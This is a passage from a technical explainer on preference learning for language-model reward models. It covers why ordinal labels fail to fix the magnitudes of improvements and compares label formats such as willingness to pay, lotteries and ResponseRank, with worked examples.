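Because the logistic curve flattens, large gaps are hard to tell apart even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Raising a gap from 10 to 11 changes the choice frequency by only 0.003 percentage points.

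Guarantees for DPO reflect this. Viano and colleagues cite a result by Huang and colleagues (2024) that bounds how far a model trained with DPO falls short of the best model in its class, measured by true score minus the KL penalty. If true scores lie between 0 and $R$, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}\,R^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of labels, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C_{\max}$ measures how much the models' responses can differ from those in the data. To keep the bound the same when $R$ rises from 1 to 2, a developer needs about 218 times as many labels ($4e^4$). A rise from 1 to 5 requires about 220 million times as many.

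This is an upper limit, and DPO's error may be much lower on real data. But Viano and colleagues report that all known methods that use only the order have this kind of exponential dependence. They prove that methods can avoid it by using sufficiently accurate rating gaps.

### Noise that varies by prompt

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators are equally sure about equal gaps. People may find formatting easier to judge than facts, since anyone can see a broken list but checking a claim takes knowledge. Let $s(x)$ be the noise scale on prompt $x$, so that

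$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s(x)}\right).$$

A reward model that ignores $s(x)$ fits the true gap divided by the noise scale.

| Improvement | True gap | Noise scale | Choice frequency | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 1 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Facts | 3 | 3 | 73% | 1 |

The factual correction is worth three times as much as the formatting fix, but the reward model gives it a fifth as much weight. Annotators prefer the better response in both cases, so someone checking the majority labels would find no mistakes.

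Dividing by the noise scale $s(x)$ multiplies the scores on each prompt by a separate positive factor. Ordinal labels don't determine these factors, so it is again impossible to infer magnitudes if the noise scale is unknown. For example, suppose the health service's annotators have a noise scale of 20 on the ibuprofen prompt and the card company's have one of 0.02. Dividing the true gaps of 100 and 0.1 by these scales gives 5 in both cases, so both groups choose the warning 99.3% of the time.

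Changing the annotators can also shift the weights. If pharmacists judge the factual pair in the table with a noise scale of 0.5, they choose the better response 99.8% of the time and the fitted gap rises from 1 to 6. The pharmacists' labels are more reliable, but the correction is worth the same to the user.

The assumption is more plausible within a narrow group of prompts. Among pairs of emails that differ only in tone, annotators probably agree more often when the difference is larger. Using that information across different kinds of prompt requires knowing how the noise scales compare, which cannot be inferred from choice frequencies. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that noise is informative about reasoning strategies such as backtracking.

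Differences among annotators also make magnitudes harder to infer. Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce the same win rate with different average gaps, because the logistic function is not a straight line. The better response wins 73% of the time if every annotator has a gap of 1, but also if half have a gap of 10 and the rest have a gap of −0.15, for an average of 4.9.

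### Choices that fit the wrong scale

Even if annotators are all alike and equally noisy on every prompt, the developer still has to know the link. Wang and colleagues show this with three outcomes, which could be the three answers about ibuprofen. Annotators prefer the full warning to the bare referral 70% of the time, the referral to the reassurance 80% of the time, and the warning to the reassurance 90.3% of the time. Both the logistic link and a piecewise linear link that becomes less steep once the gap exceeds 0.3 fit these figures.

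| Link | Warning | Referral | Reassurance | 61% warning, 39% reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Bent line | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 |

A model that always gives the referral is better than the mixed model in the last column under the logistic link, but worse under the bent line. Perfect knowledge of the choice frequencies therefore doesn't settle which model is best. (The shares of 61% and 39% are swapped in the original proof, apparently by mistake, since always giving the referral would then be better under both links.)

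The difference is small here, but it can grow at high choice frequencies. Under the logistic link, an improvement that annotators choose 99.99% of the time counts 9.2 times as much as one they choose 73% of the time. Under a link based on the normal distribution, another common assumption, it counts 6.0 times as much.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinal data can fail even when choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In their Theorem 3.4, an annotator prefers a response worth $u_1$ to one worth $u_2$ with probability

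$$\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2} = \sigma(\log u_1 - \log u_2).$$

The fitted score is then the logarithm of the response's worth, so the gap between two scores gives the ratio of the responses' values, not the difference between them. Suppose the two responses to one prompt are worth 0.9 and 0.1, and the two responses to another are worth 0.009 and 0.001. Annotators choose the better response 90% of the time on both prompts, although the first improvement is worth 0.8 and the second 0.008. Testing how well the scores predict choices would not reveal this discrepancy.

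With this kind of noise, the best reachable model is better than the algorithm's choice by a factor of at least a constant times $m$, the number of strategies, for the worst-case set of values. The worst-case bound without noise grew only with $\sqrt{m}$. The bound with noise is larger because its proof uses prompts with different total values, not because of the noise.

### What the fitted scores recover

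Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution of stored triples without assuming that annotators have scores in mind. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The fitted score is then

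$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. It measures how much more common a response is among the chosen ones than among the rejected ones. If a particular warning makes up 60% of chosen answers and 6% of rejected ones, its score is $\log 10$, or 2.3. A correctly spelled birthday message with the same shares gets the same score.

Developers can create this independence by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The score then reflects how the two models differ. If both models give the ibuprofen warning equally often, the warning's score is zero, no matter how much harm it prevents.

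Independence fails badly when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, such as by correcting the spelling in a birthday message. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data. If it is, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons, as in Gopalan and colleagues' result for DPO.

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time, and the dataset contains all three comparisons equally often. A 90% choice frequency implies a gap of 2.2, but the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C. The best fit puts neighbouring responses 1.63 apart, so the model predicts 84%, 84% and 96% instead of 90% for each comparison.

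Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by altering choice frequencies so that no set of scores could reproduce them. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the closest Bradley–Terry solution, and the typical error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice frequencies fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points on data that followed the model. More labels can therefore make a reward model's scores more stable without making its predictions correct.

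### A check against stated magnitudes

Whitfill and Slocum compared the magnitudes that reward models infer from ordinal labels with how much labelers said they would pay for improvements. The stated values were more concentrated around their peak than a logistic distribution, and their tails fell off faster. They take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

The shape of the distribution is weak evidence, however. The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes repeated judgments of one pair. It does not restrict how gaps vary across pairs, which depends on which pairs the dataset contains. A dataset with many trivial differences would have a sharp peak near zero even if every choice followed the model.

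In a second, more direct test, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the stated values and another with DPO on the order alone. They then compared each model's implied score differences with the stated values on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on the values. They argue that the two errors should have been similar if the worth of responses could be inferred from the choices between them.

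This result is in the direction Whitfill and Slocum expect, but a mismatch of units could explain part of it. DPO has no information about the scale labelers use to state their values. If two improvements are worth 1 and 3 and DPO assigns them 2 and 6, the relative weights are correct but the mean squared error is 5. Halving the DPO scores reduces the error to zero, but Whitfill and Slocum don't mention rescaling when they describe the test. A model trained on the values can also achieve a lower error just by learning their average size. Fitting the best single scaling factor for DPO before measuring the error would make the comparison fairer.

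### Shared features as a common scale

The other reply to the theorem works even without noise in the labels. Suppose an annotator who always reports the true order compares a correct but clumsy answer with a fluent answer that contains a mistake. The choice shows which quality matters more on that prompt. If the balance between accuracy and style is the same on every prompt, the choice also shows how to weigh a correction on one prompt against a stylistic improvement on another.

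Conjoint measurement, a theory from mathematical psychology, explains how order can reveal magnitude. Suppose an answer's worth is the sum of one part that depends on its accuracy and another that depends on its style. If an annotator is indifferent between an answer with one correct fact in polished prose and an answer with two correct facts in plain prose, the second fact is worth as much as the polish. If the annotator is also indifferent between two facts in polished prose and three in plain prose, the third fact is worth the same again. Repeating this produces a scale for accuracy whose equal steps are each worth as much as the polish. Ordinary choices can locate each point of indifference by approaching it from both sides.

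Suppose an annotator comparing answers to the Berlin Wall question prefers the one with the correct date when it is 4 style points worse, but not when it is 6 points worse. Correcting the date is then worth between 4 and 6 style points. If correcting the ibuprofen answer is worth the same, and the improvements to the birthday message and the email are worth one point each, Model A gains between 4 and 6 points and Model B gains 2. The developer can then choose Model A using only the annotator's preference order.

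This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows every possible set of weights. Assuming a shared ratio rules out most of them. In fact, one feature with a constant worth would be enough. Suppose

$$r(x,y) = c\,q(y) + h(x,y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the style score, $c$ is the worth of a style point on every prompt, and $h$ covers everything else. Multiplying one prompt's scores by a factor $a(x)$ would change the worth of a style point there from $c$ to $a(x)\,c$, which the assumption forbids unless $a(x)$ is the same for all prompts. Style serves as a currency in which annotators can price other improvements.

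### When the trade-off changes between prompts

In the running example, the trade-off differs between the health service and the card company. The health service values the ibuprofen correction at 100 and a style point at 0.2, a ratio of 500. For the card company the ratio is 0.5. If they used the ratio of about 5 from the history question, both would choose badly. The health service would accept 20 style improvements in place of the medical correction, giving up 100 to gain 4. The card company would choose Model A, although Model B is worth four times as much to it.

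Assuming that a feature has the same weight on every prompt is weaker than assuming that a response has the same worth on every prompt, because the same words can be accurate on one prompt and wrong on another. But with constant feature weights, an error about blood thinners still counts as much as an error about the Berlin Wall.

A developer could give accuracy a separate weight on medical prompts and estimate it from medical pairs, but this requires stylistic differences large enough to offset the correction. If the correction is worth 500 style points and the best and worst prose differ by only 10, the corrected response wins every comparison, and the developer learns only that the correction is worth more than 10 points. If an annotator overlooks the medical error, that annotator's choices will make accuracy seem worthless.

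The features must also be right. The model that Zhu and colleagues analyse has one set of weights for all prompts, and it can learn the balance between two features only from comparisons in which both differ. Pairs that differ in accuracy alone or style alone show that both are good, but without noise they don't reveal the ratio of their weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which a reward model with this linear form ranks two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. The model has to fit all comparisons with the same weights, so the more influential comparisons can override a unanimous choice. Later work extends the result to more flexible reward models.

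Developers can partly test whether a feature such as style has a constant worth by comparing it with a second feature, such as brevity. They could measure the ratio at which annotators trade style points for a shorter answer, first on medical prompts and then on birthday messages. If the two ratios differ, style and brevity can't both have a constant worth. Equal ratios would be encouraging but not conclusive, since both features could be worth ten times as much on one kind of prompt as on the other.

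## Collecting labels that carry magnitude

A developer who can't infer the relative weights of improvements from the order of responses can ask annotators for them. The question has to put improvements on different prompts on one scale, and annotators have to be able to answer it consistently. These requirements tend to conflict, because questions that give enough information about magnitude to determine the weights are often hard to answer.

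### Eight formats

| Format | Question for the annotator | What the answer determines | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Is either response clearly better? | Whether the gap exceeds a threshold | Almost none | A large gap looks the same as a vast one |
| Graded label | Slightly or much better? | Which of a few bands the gap falls in | One more click | Annotators draw the bands differently |
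| Absolute score | How good is each response, from 1 to 100? | The gap, if every point is worth the same | One judgment per response | The ends of the scale cap the gap |
| Reference improvement | If fixing "brithday" counts as 1, what does this count as? | The ratio to the reference | One number per pair | Annotators may value the reference differently |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay for the better response? | The gap in money | 6–10% more time in one project | Stated amounts may differ from real ones |
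| Fixed budget | Divide 100 points among these 20 improvements | Ratios within the batch | Reading the whole batch before answering | Points depend on what else is in the batch |
| Lottery | A sure spelling fix, or a small chance of the medical fix? | The ratio, once the annotator is indifferent | Several choices per ratio | People judge small chances poorly |
| Comparison of improvements | Which of these two improvements would you rather have? | The order of gaps across prompts | Reading two pairs per answer | Order alone doesn't give ratios |

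### Ties and graded labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that an annotator who finds two responses equally good but can only choose "better" or "worse" adds noise either way. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the first of two emails to the second. With two buttons, a label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.24. If there is also a tie button that counts as 0.5, and annotators press it 80% of the time and otherwise choose the first email, the labels still average 0.6, but their variance falls to 0.04.

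In experiments, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* found that finer labels improved reward models on data like the training data and on other data. Including a certain proportion of tied pairs also helped. The paper proves that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee on performance with new data.

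The method turns each grade into a percentage and assumes that annotators' percentages are right on average. The paper advises developers to put the numbers in the annotation guidelines, for example 70% for "slightly better". The summary of its conference version uses 60% for the same grade. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and 70% to 0.85, so using 70% instead of 60% roughly doubles the weight of every slight improvement.

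Such percentages improve the estimate of how often people choose each response, but that frequency is a poor measure of how much an improvement matters when nearly everyone prefers both the ibuprofen warning and the correct spelling. A developer who wants magnitudes would have to define the grades by consequences instead. "Slightly better" could mean that the user would barely notice the difference, and "much better" that it could affect the user's health or money. Even then, the top grade would cover harms as different as a wasted afternoon and a death.

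*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) in which users sort items into tiers, such as good, acceptable and dangerous, and then compare the sizes of the steps between tiers. They might say that moving from dangerous to acceptable is worth twice as much as moving from acceptable to good. This puts improvements on different prompts on one scale, if each tier means the same thing on every prompt.

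### Absolute scores

Scoring four responses to a prompt separately takes four judgments, while comparing every pair takes six. Unlike the other formats in the table, separate scores also show whether both responses in a pair were bad, which a developer concerned with the worst failure needs to know.

Besides being used inconsistently, rating scales limit how much more one improvement can count than another. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest gap is 4 points and the smallest is 1, so no improvement can count more than four times as much as another. On a scale from 1 to 100, the limit is 99 times. The health service's ratio of 500 between the ibuprofen correction and the spelling fix doesn't fit on either scale. A slider has the same limit. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one by Wilde and colleagues (2021) that runs from −1 to 1, which users move further from the centre the stronger their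 preference.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset to measure how much different kinds of feedback help recover annotators' combined preference. Binary choices supplied most of the information, and scores and written comments added only a modest amount. But the survey describes what binary choices recover as the general direction of a preference, and even a score that perfectly recorded the size of every improvement could add almost nothing to a test of direction. The result is a reason not to collect scores just to get the order right, but it leaves open whether scores help in weighing improvements across prompts.

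### A reference improvement or a fixed budget

The annotator compares each improvement with a reference improvement and states the ratio directly. If fixing "brithday" counts as 1, the health service would rate the ibuprofen correction at 500 and the smoother email at 1. The scale has no upper limit and doesn't involve money.

The reference should be a medium-sized improvement that annotators value alike. If the medical correction were the reference, the spelling fix would count as 0.002, and few people can tell 0.002 from 0.004. A medium-sized reference, such as correcting the date of the Berlin Wall's fall, keeps most answers between 0.01 and 100. If one annotator values that correction twice as much as another does, the first will give every other improvement half as large a number, even if the two agree about everything else.

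Giving annotators a fixed number of points to divide forces them to trade improvements off against each other. If the health service divided 100 points among the three improvements in the running example in proportion to their worth, it would give 99.6 to the ibuprofen correction and 0.2 to each of the others. Rounded to whole points, the split would be 100, 0 and 0.

Points from different batches aren't directly comparable. If a batch consists of ten equally important medical corrections, each gets 10 points, although the ibuprofen correction got 99.6 in the other batch. Including the same improvement in every batch can link them, much like a reference improvement. The wording of the instructions also matters, because someone told to put points where they do the most good, rather than in proportion to worth, might sensibly put all 100 on the most valuable improvement.

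### Lotteries

In a lottery, the annotator chooses between a sure small improvement and a chance of a large one. If the annotator is indifferent when the chance is $p$, the large improvement is worth $1/p$ times the small one. The health service, for example, is indifferent between certainly fixing "brithday" and a 0.2% chance of correcting the ibuprofen answer, so it values the correction 500 times as much. The calculation needs no currency or reference value. The method follows from the conditions under which a developer's preferences between models add up across prompts, because under those conditions a 0.2% chance of an improvement is worth 0.2% as much as the improvement itself.

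Annotators can make a few ordinary choices, each narrowing the range, instead of naming the probability. If the ratio is between 1 and 10,000 and the annotator never errs, four choices are enough to find it to within about a factor of two, and seven to within about 10%.

Small probabilities are the weak point, because an annotator who treats 0.2% and 0.3% alike can't distinguish a ratio of 500 from one of 333. The developer can avoid asking about very small chances by comparing both improvements with a third of medium size. If the spelling fix is as good as a 20% chance of correcting the Berlin Wall date, and that correction is as good as a 1% chance of correcting the ibuprofen answer, then the spelling fix is as good as a $20\% \times 1\% = 0.2\%$ chance of the medical correction. But errors multiply along such a chain, so two answers that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high.

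The developer could also replace chances with counts and ask how many birthday messages with a spelling mistake would be as bad as one dangerous answer about ibuprofen. To answer, annotators have to accept openly that such harms can be added up. Those who reject this will refuse to give a number, so the developer learns that a weighted sum doesn't describe their preferences.

### Comparing two improvements

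Annotators can also compare improvements without giving any numbers. They look at the ibuprofen pair and the birthday pair and say which of the two improvements they would rather have. Because the pairs come from different prompts, the answer provides information that comparing responses to one prompt cannot.

In theory, enough of these answers determine the whole scale. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Suppes and Winet (1955), who proved that a complete ordering of the differences between options fixes their underlying values up to a choice of zero and unit. The proof requires a rich set of options, including one roughly halfway between any two others, which a preference dataset is not guaranteed to have.

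When there are only a few improvements, ranking them may not settle which model is better. Suppose annotators rank the ibuprofen correction above both the spelling fix and the smoother email. Values of 100, 0.2 and 0.2 fit this ranking, and so do 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Model A, which makes the medical correction, is far better under the first set, but Model B is better under the second because its two small improvements add up to 0.4. The developer would need to ask annotators to compare bundles, such as one medical correction against ten spelling fixes, then against a hundred.

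The number of questions also grows quickly. Ranking 1,000 improvements takes at least about 8,500 comparisons, each of which requires reading two prompts and four responses. Comparing each new improvement with a few well-chosen references would take less work and still place it in a range.

DistQ, a method by Feng and colleagues (2025), uses a similar question. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, users see two comparisons, select the one that is easier to distinguish, and then judge it. This wording would mislead a developer looking for relative weights, because the easier comparison may be the less important one. A misspelled "birthday" is much easier to distinguish from the correct spelling than a dangerous answer about ibuprofen is from a safe one.

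### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum chose willingness to pay because money is already a common scale, with five dollars worth five times as much as one dollar whatever they buy, and because people are used to comparing unlike things by price. They assume that a dollar is worth the same to an annotator no matter how much the annotator has already spent. Under that assumption, if annotators reported their true values for enough pairs, the amounts would determine the scores by which the annotators rank whole models, up to changes that don't affect the ranking.

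The assumption is reasonable for small sums but weaker for large ones. A student who would pay 20 cents for correct spelling would have to pay $100 for the medical correction to match the health service's ratio. Avoiding a hospital stay might be worth much more than that to the student, but they can't pay more than they have.

An amount can also reflect doubt about which response is better. Suppose an annotator is 99% sure that "birthday" is the better spelling, with 0.2 at stake, and only 70% sure that the ibuprofen warning is right, with 100 at stake. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the spelling is worth $0.99 \times 0.2 - 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.196$ to this annotator, and the warning is worth $70 - 30 = 40$. The more important pair still gets the larger amount, even though the annotator is less confident about it. But the ratio between the amounts is about 204, while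 a pharmacist who was sure of both would have given amounts with a ratio of 500.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) studies the link between confidence and value more generally. It compares situations in which a person learns more or less about two options before choosing between them, and ranks these situations by the randomness of the person's choices, their confidence, and the average benefit from choosing. In general, the rankings on any two of these measures don't determine the ranking on the third. Randomness and confidence depend on how often the person picks the better option, while the benefit also depends on how much better it is. The payment a person would require to switch to the other option does track the benefit, if the payment is in units of benefit. This supports asking for amounts instead of certainty, though money measures benefit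 only to the extent that a dollar is always worth the same.

### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of over 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments. The prompts and response pairs came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set and from Chatbot Arena. Some of the five labellers were undergraduates, and the others were Upwork freelancers with experience labelling responses. They earned about $15 an hour on average.

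The labelers put the response they preferred on top and entered a number. The instructions defined this number as the most they would be happy to spend to get the preferred response instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they should prefer to take the worse response and keep the money.

For some of the data, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked labelers for all other values relative to it, rather than in money. They included both kinds of label to make the dataset as large as possible. A figure early in their paper describes amounts taken from a fixed budget across all prompts, but the instructions in the appendix don't include a budget, and the conclusion lists fixed budgets and lotteries as ideas for future work.

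The labelers informally estimated that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a response. If they are right, the time needed for 10,000 ordinary labels would produce about 9,100 to 9,400 labels with amounts. In either case, most of the work is reading the responses.

The quality of the amounts is harder to judge. Whitfill and Slocum report about 67% "congruence" between labelers on a small shared set but don't define the term. It presumably means that labelers chose the same response, in which case it doesn't measure whether they gave similar amounts. The training data can't be used to check this either, because each judgment comes from a single labeler. A correlation between different labelers' amounts for the same pairs would be more informative, as would asking one labeler about the same pair twice, a week apart.

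The labelers also received bonuses for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by congruence. This encourages labelers to guess what the others will say, which may improve the ordering but gives them no reason to report their own values truthfully.

### Two examples from the data

Whitfill and Slocum print two labelled pairs to show that the amounts make sense. The pair about data structures has a high value, and the pair about the nuclear family has a low one.

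In the data-structures pair, valued at 6.34, the rejected response is the error message "#NAME?". Spreadsheets show this error when they process text as a formula, for instance because it starts with an equals sign or a hyphen. The original response may have been an ordinary list that was lost when someone opened the file. If this happened before the labeling, the labeler reasonably put a high value on getting an answer at all. If it happened afterwards, the labeler was comparing against a response that is no longer in the data.

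Either way, the pair is a poor guide for training, because its large magnitude is attached to a mistake, "#NAME?", that a language model would almost never make. An ordinal dataset would count this faulty record as one win, but with magnitudes it counts as much as about 49 pairs like the low-value one. Developers who collect magnitudes should read the pairs with the largest values before using them, because errors in those pairs do the most damage.

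In the "nuclear family" pair, valued at 0.13, the preferred response adds that the term derives from the central part of an atom. Whitfill and Slocum describe both answers as accurate, but this etymology needs checking. "Nucleus" is Latin for kernel, and biologists used it for the core of a cell decades before physicists used it for the core of an atom. The family term could have come from the general meaning of a core. If so, the labeler placed extra value on a confident false statement that made the answer look more informative. The label would still be wrong, though the small value limits the damage.

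The two numbers also have no stated unit, so they could be dollars, multiples of the reference improvement, or scaled amounts. If they came from different labelers, the ratio of 49 depends on how Whitfill and Slocum put the labelers' values on a common scale.

### Stated amounts and real payments

Nobody in the project paid for a response. What people say they would pay can differ from what they actually pay, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that collecting the money would be ideal, but cite a meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues (2005) to argue that the two amounts usually don't differ greatly.

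A bias in the stated amounts distorts relative weights only if it varies with the kind of improvement. If every labeler states twice the true amount for every improvement, the ratios stay the same. But labelers don't have to pay the amounts they state, and a large amount for medical safety sounds responsible, while admitting that one would pay for a friendlier tone may feel silly. A labeler might triple the amount for the ibuprofen correction and halve the one for the email, which would raise the ratio between them from 500 to 3,000. Evidence about the average size of the bias wouldn't reveal this. Labelers also lack the practice they have with buying consumer goods, since hardly anyone has ever paid to replace one chatbot answer with another.

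Annotators can make real payments on a small scale. Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which draws a price at random after the person has stated an amount. Suppose an annotator has $5 to spend, the better response is worth $2 to them, and they state $2. If the price is $1.50, they pay it and receive the better response. If the price is $3, they keep their money and receive the worse one. Had they stated $4, they would have paid $3 for something worth $2 to them, so they do best by stating its true value.

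The method works only if the annotator really wants an answer, so the questions must be the annotator's own. A developer also can't deliberately give someone dangerous medical advice. The developer could still run the method on harmless prompts, compare the results with stated amounts for the same pairs, and see whether the bias differs between, say, factual corrections and improvements in tone.

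### Putting annotators on one scale

Some labelers state large amounts for everything because they are rich or generous. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. If two labelers have the same priorities, but one has ten times the income and therefore states amounts ten times as large, this division makes their labels match.

With five labelers who label different pairs, rescaling each labeler's amounts multiplies five parts of the dataset by five different numbers, which changes their relative weights. The stated justification is that multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of models, but that holds only for a single set of scores. The rescaling gives the right weights only if the labelers' amounts would have had the same spread on a common scale.

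In an extreme case, a pharmacist labels three medical pairs at $50, $100 and $150, and a copy editor labels three emails at $0.10, $0.20 and $0.30. The standard deviations are $50 and $0.10. Dividing each person's labels by their standard deviation turns both sets into 1, 2 and 3, which erases the 500-fold difference between medicine and style.

Random assignment of pairs to annotators prevents this, because everyone then sees a similar mix. But it sends medical pairs to people who can't judge them. If the developer wants specialists, all annotators can label a small set of shared pairs that need no special knowledge. The developer scales each annotator's amounts so that the shared pairs get matching amounts across annotators. In the extreme case, the pharmacist and the copy editor would both assign amounts to a spelling fix and a needless refusal, and scaling would preserve the size of the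 pharmacist's medical amounts relative to the pharmacist's amounts for those two shared items.

The standard deviation is also sensitive to typing errors. Suppose 99 of an annotator's 100 amounts average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the annotator types 100 instead of 1.00 for the last. The standard deviation rises to about 10, so the other 99 labels count for only a tenth of what they should. A median or another measure that ignores extreme values would avoid this.

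Whitfill and Slocum found that the scaled amounts from all labelers form a single peak, and see this as a sign that the labelers' scales are compatible. This is weak evidence because dividing each set of amounts by its own spread makes the sets overlap, and would tend to produce one peak even if the labelers meant very different things by the same number.

### Whose weights the labels record

Whether to scale is also a value judgment. Scaling gives every annotator's labels the same spread, which keeps the annotator who states the largest amounts from having the most influence. But it also means that an annotator who really does care more about everything has no more influence than one who is indifferent.

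Whitfill and Slocum's theory concerns the developer's own preferences, but the amounts came from five hired labelers, who were asked what they themselves would spend. A healthy student who takes no blood thinners could truthfully answer zero for the ibuprofen correction. Asking labelers to answer as the user who sent the prompt would serve the purpose better, and a developer with its own priorities could ask what the company should be willing to pay.

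Such an amount is for one answer to one user. The developer's weight for a prompt must also reflect how often users send it. If the card company's users ask about ibuprofen once for every 1,000 requests for a birthday message, a correction worth 100 each time counts as $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, against 0.2 for the spelling fix. These values made Model B the right choice for the card company. If a dataset samples prompts in proportion to use, the number of pairs already accounts for frequency. If the developer adds medical pairs to improve coverage, the weight of each medical pair must be reduced to compensate.

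### Ranking comparisons by indirect signals

Asking for magnitudes takes effort, and existing datasets rarely contain them. Some datasets record how long each choice took, or several people's choices for the same pair. Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to use such signals without assuming exactly how they relate to preference strength.

The method first divides the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing. One annotator's labels could form a group, because fast and slow workers would otherwise mix. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from the strongest to the weakest signal. For response times, the fastest choice comes first. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this order. Let $s_j$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one in the comparison ranked $j$-th out of $k$. The probability of the observed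 ranking is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next item from those that remain. The 1 in the denominator comes from an artificial last item with a score of zero. Every real comparison should rank above this item, which pushes each $s_j$ to be positive, so the reward model learns to prefer the chosen response. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without a signal.

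Suppose an annotator chose the ibuprofen warning in two seconds and the smoother email in six. If the reward model has a gap of 2 for the warning and 1 for the email, the ranking that puts the warning above the email has a probability of $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.49$. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.22. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it ignores which pair has the larger gap.

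These rankings compare improvements on different prompts, which ordinary preference labels never do. But the signal supplies only the order of the improvements. The sizes of the gaps between them still come from the assumed Plackett–Luce formula and from what the reward model learns elsewhere.

### Agreement and response time on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals on MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 annotators, judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. The researchers removed long texts, kept 2,000 pairs for testing, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one randomly chosen annotation per pair.

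The agreement score was the average of four votes. A clear preference for the chosen response counted as 1, a slight one as 0.5, and a tie as 0, while preferences for the other response counted as −1 or −0.5. Three clear votes and one slight vote for the chosen response give 0.875. Two slight votes for it, one slight vote against it and one tie give 0.125.

The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models recognize better responses.

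| Signal for ranking the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Using the agreement signal improved the score by 3.0 points, and with about 30% fewer pairs it matched the Bradley–Terry model trained on all of them. But the signal uses four judgments per pair, so the smaller set required about 2.8 times as many judgments as the full set with one judgment per pair. A developer who has to pay for the extra judgments might do better to label more pairs.

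The extra information alone doesn't explain the gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley–Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The ranking method is sensitive to bad signals, though. When they shuffled the strength values of half the annotations, it did worse than Bradley–Terry. Rankings of only two comparisons were more robust.

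Overfitting explains part of the results on MultiPref's own test pairs. The Bradley–Terry model reached 74.2% accuracy after two passes through the data but only 70.9% after three. Even a random ranking reached 72.2% after three passes, so some of ResponseRank's benefit there is unrelated to the strength of preferences.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model puts the right response first. The gain from agreement therefore shows that the model orders responses better, which is useful but doesn't establish that it weighs improvements better. Agreement combines how often four people chose a response with some information about how strongly they said they preferred it. All four would probably state a clear preference for the correct spelling of "birthday", so that pair would rank at the top. An improvement that matters more but takes expertise to recognize would rank lower.

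The strength that annotators state comes closer to what a developer wants to know, but its gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because annotators' reports are noisy and because a ranking needs comparisons of different strengths. Slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength and added nothing beyond an ordinary label.

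Response time did no better than a random order. The recorded time included marking the strength, rating separate qualities and writing justifications, so it was a poor measure of how long the decision itself took. It depended mostly on the length of the text. For a typical annotator, its correlation was 0.47 with length and −0.08 with agreement. Also grouping the comparisons by length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05.

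### Response times in other studies

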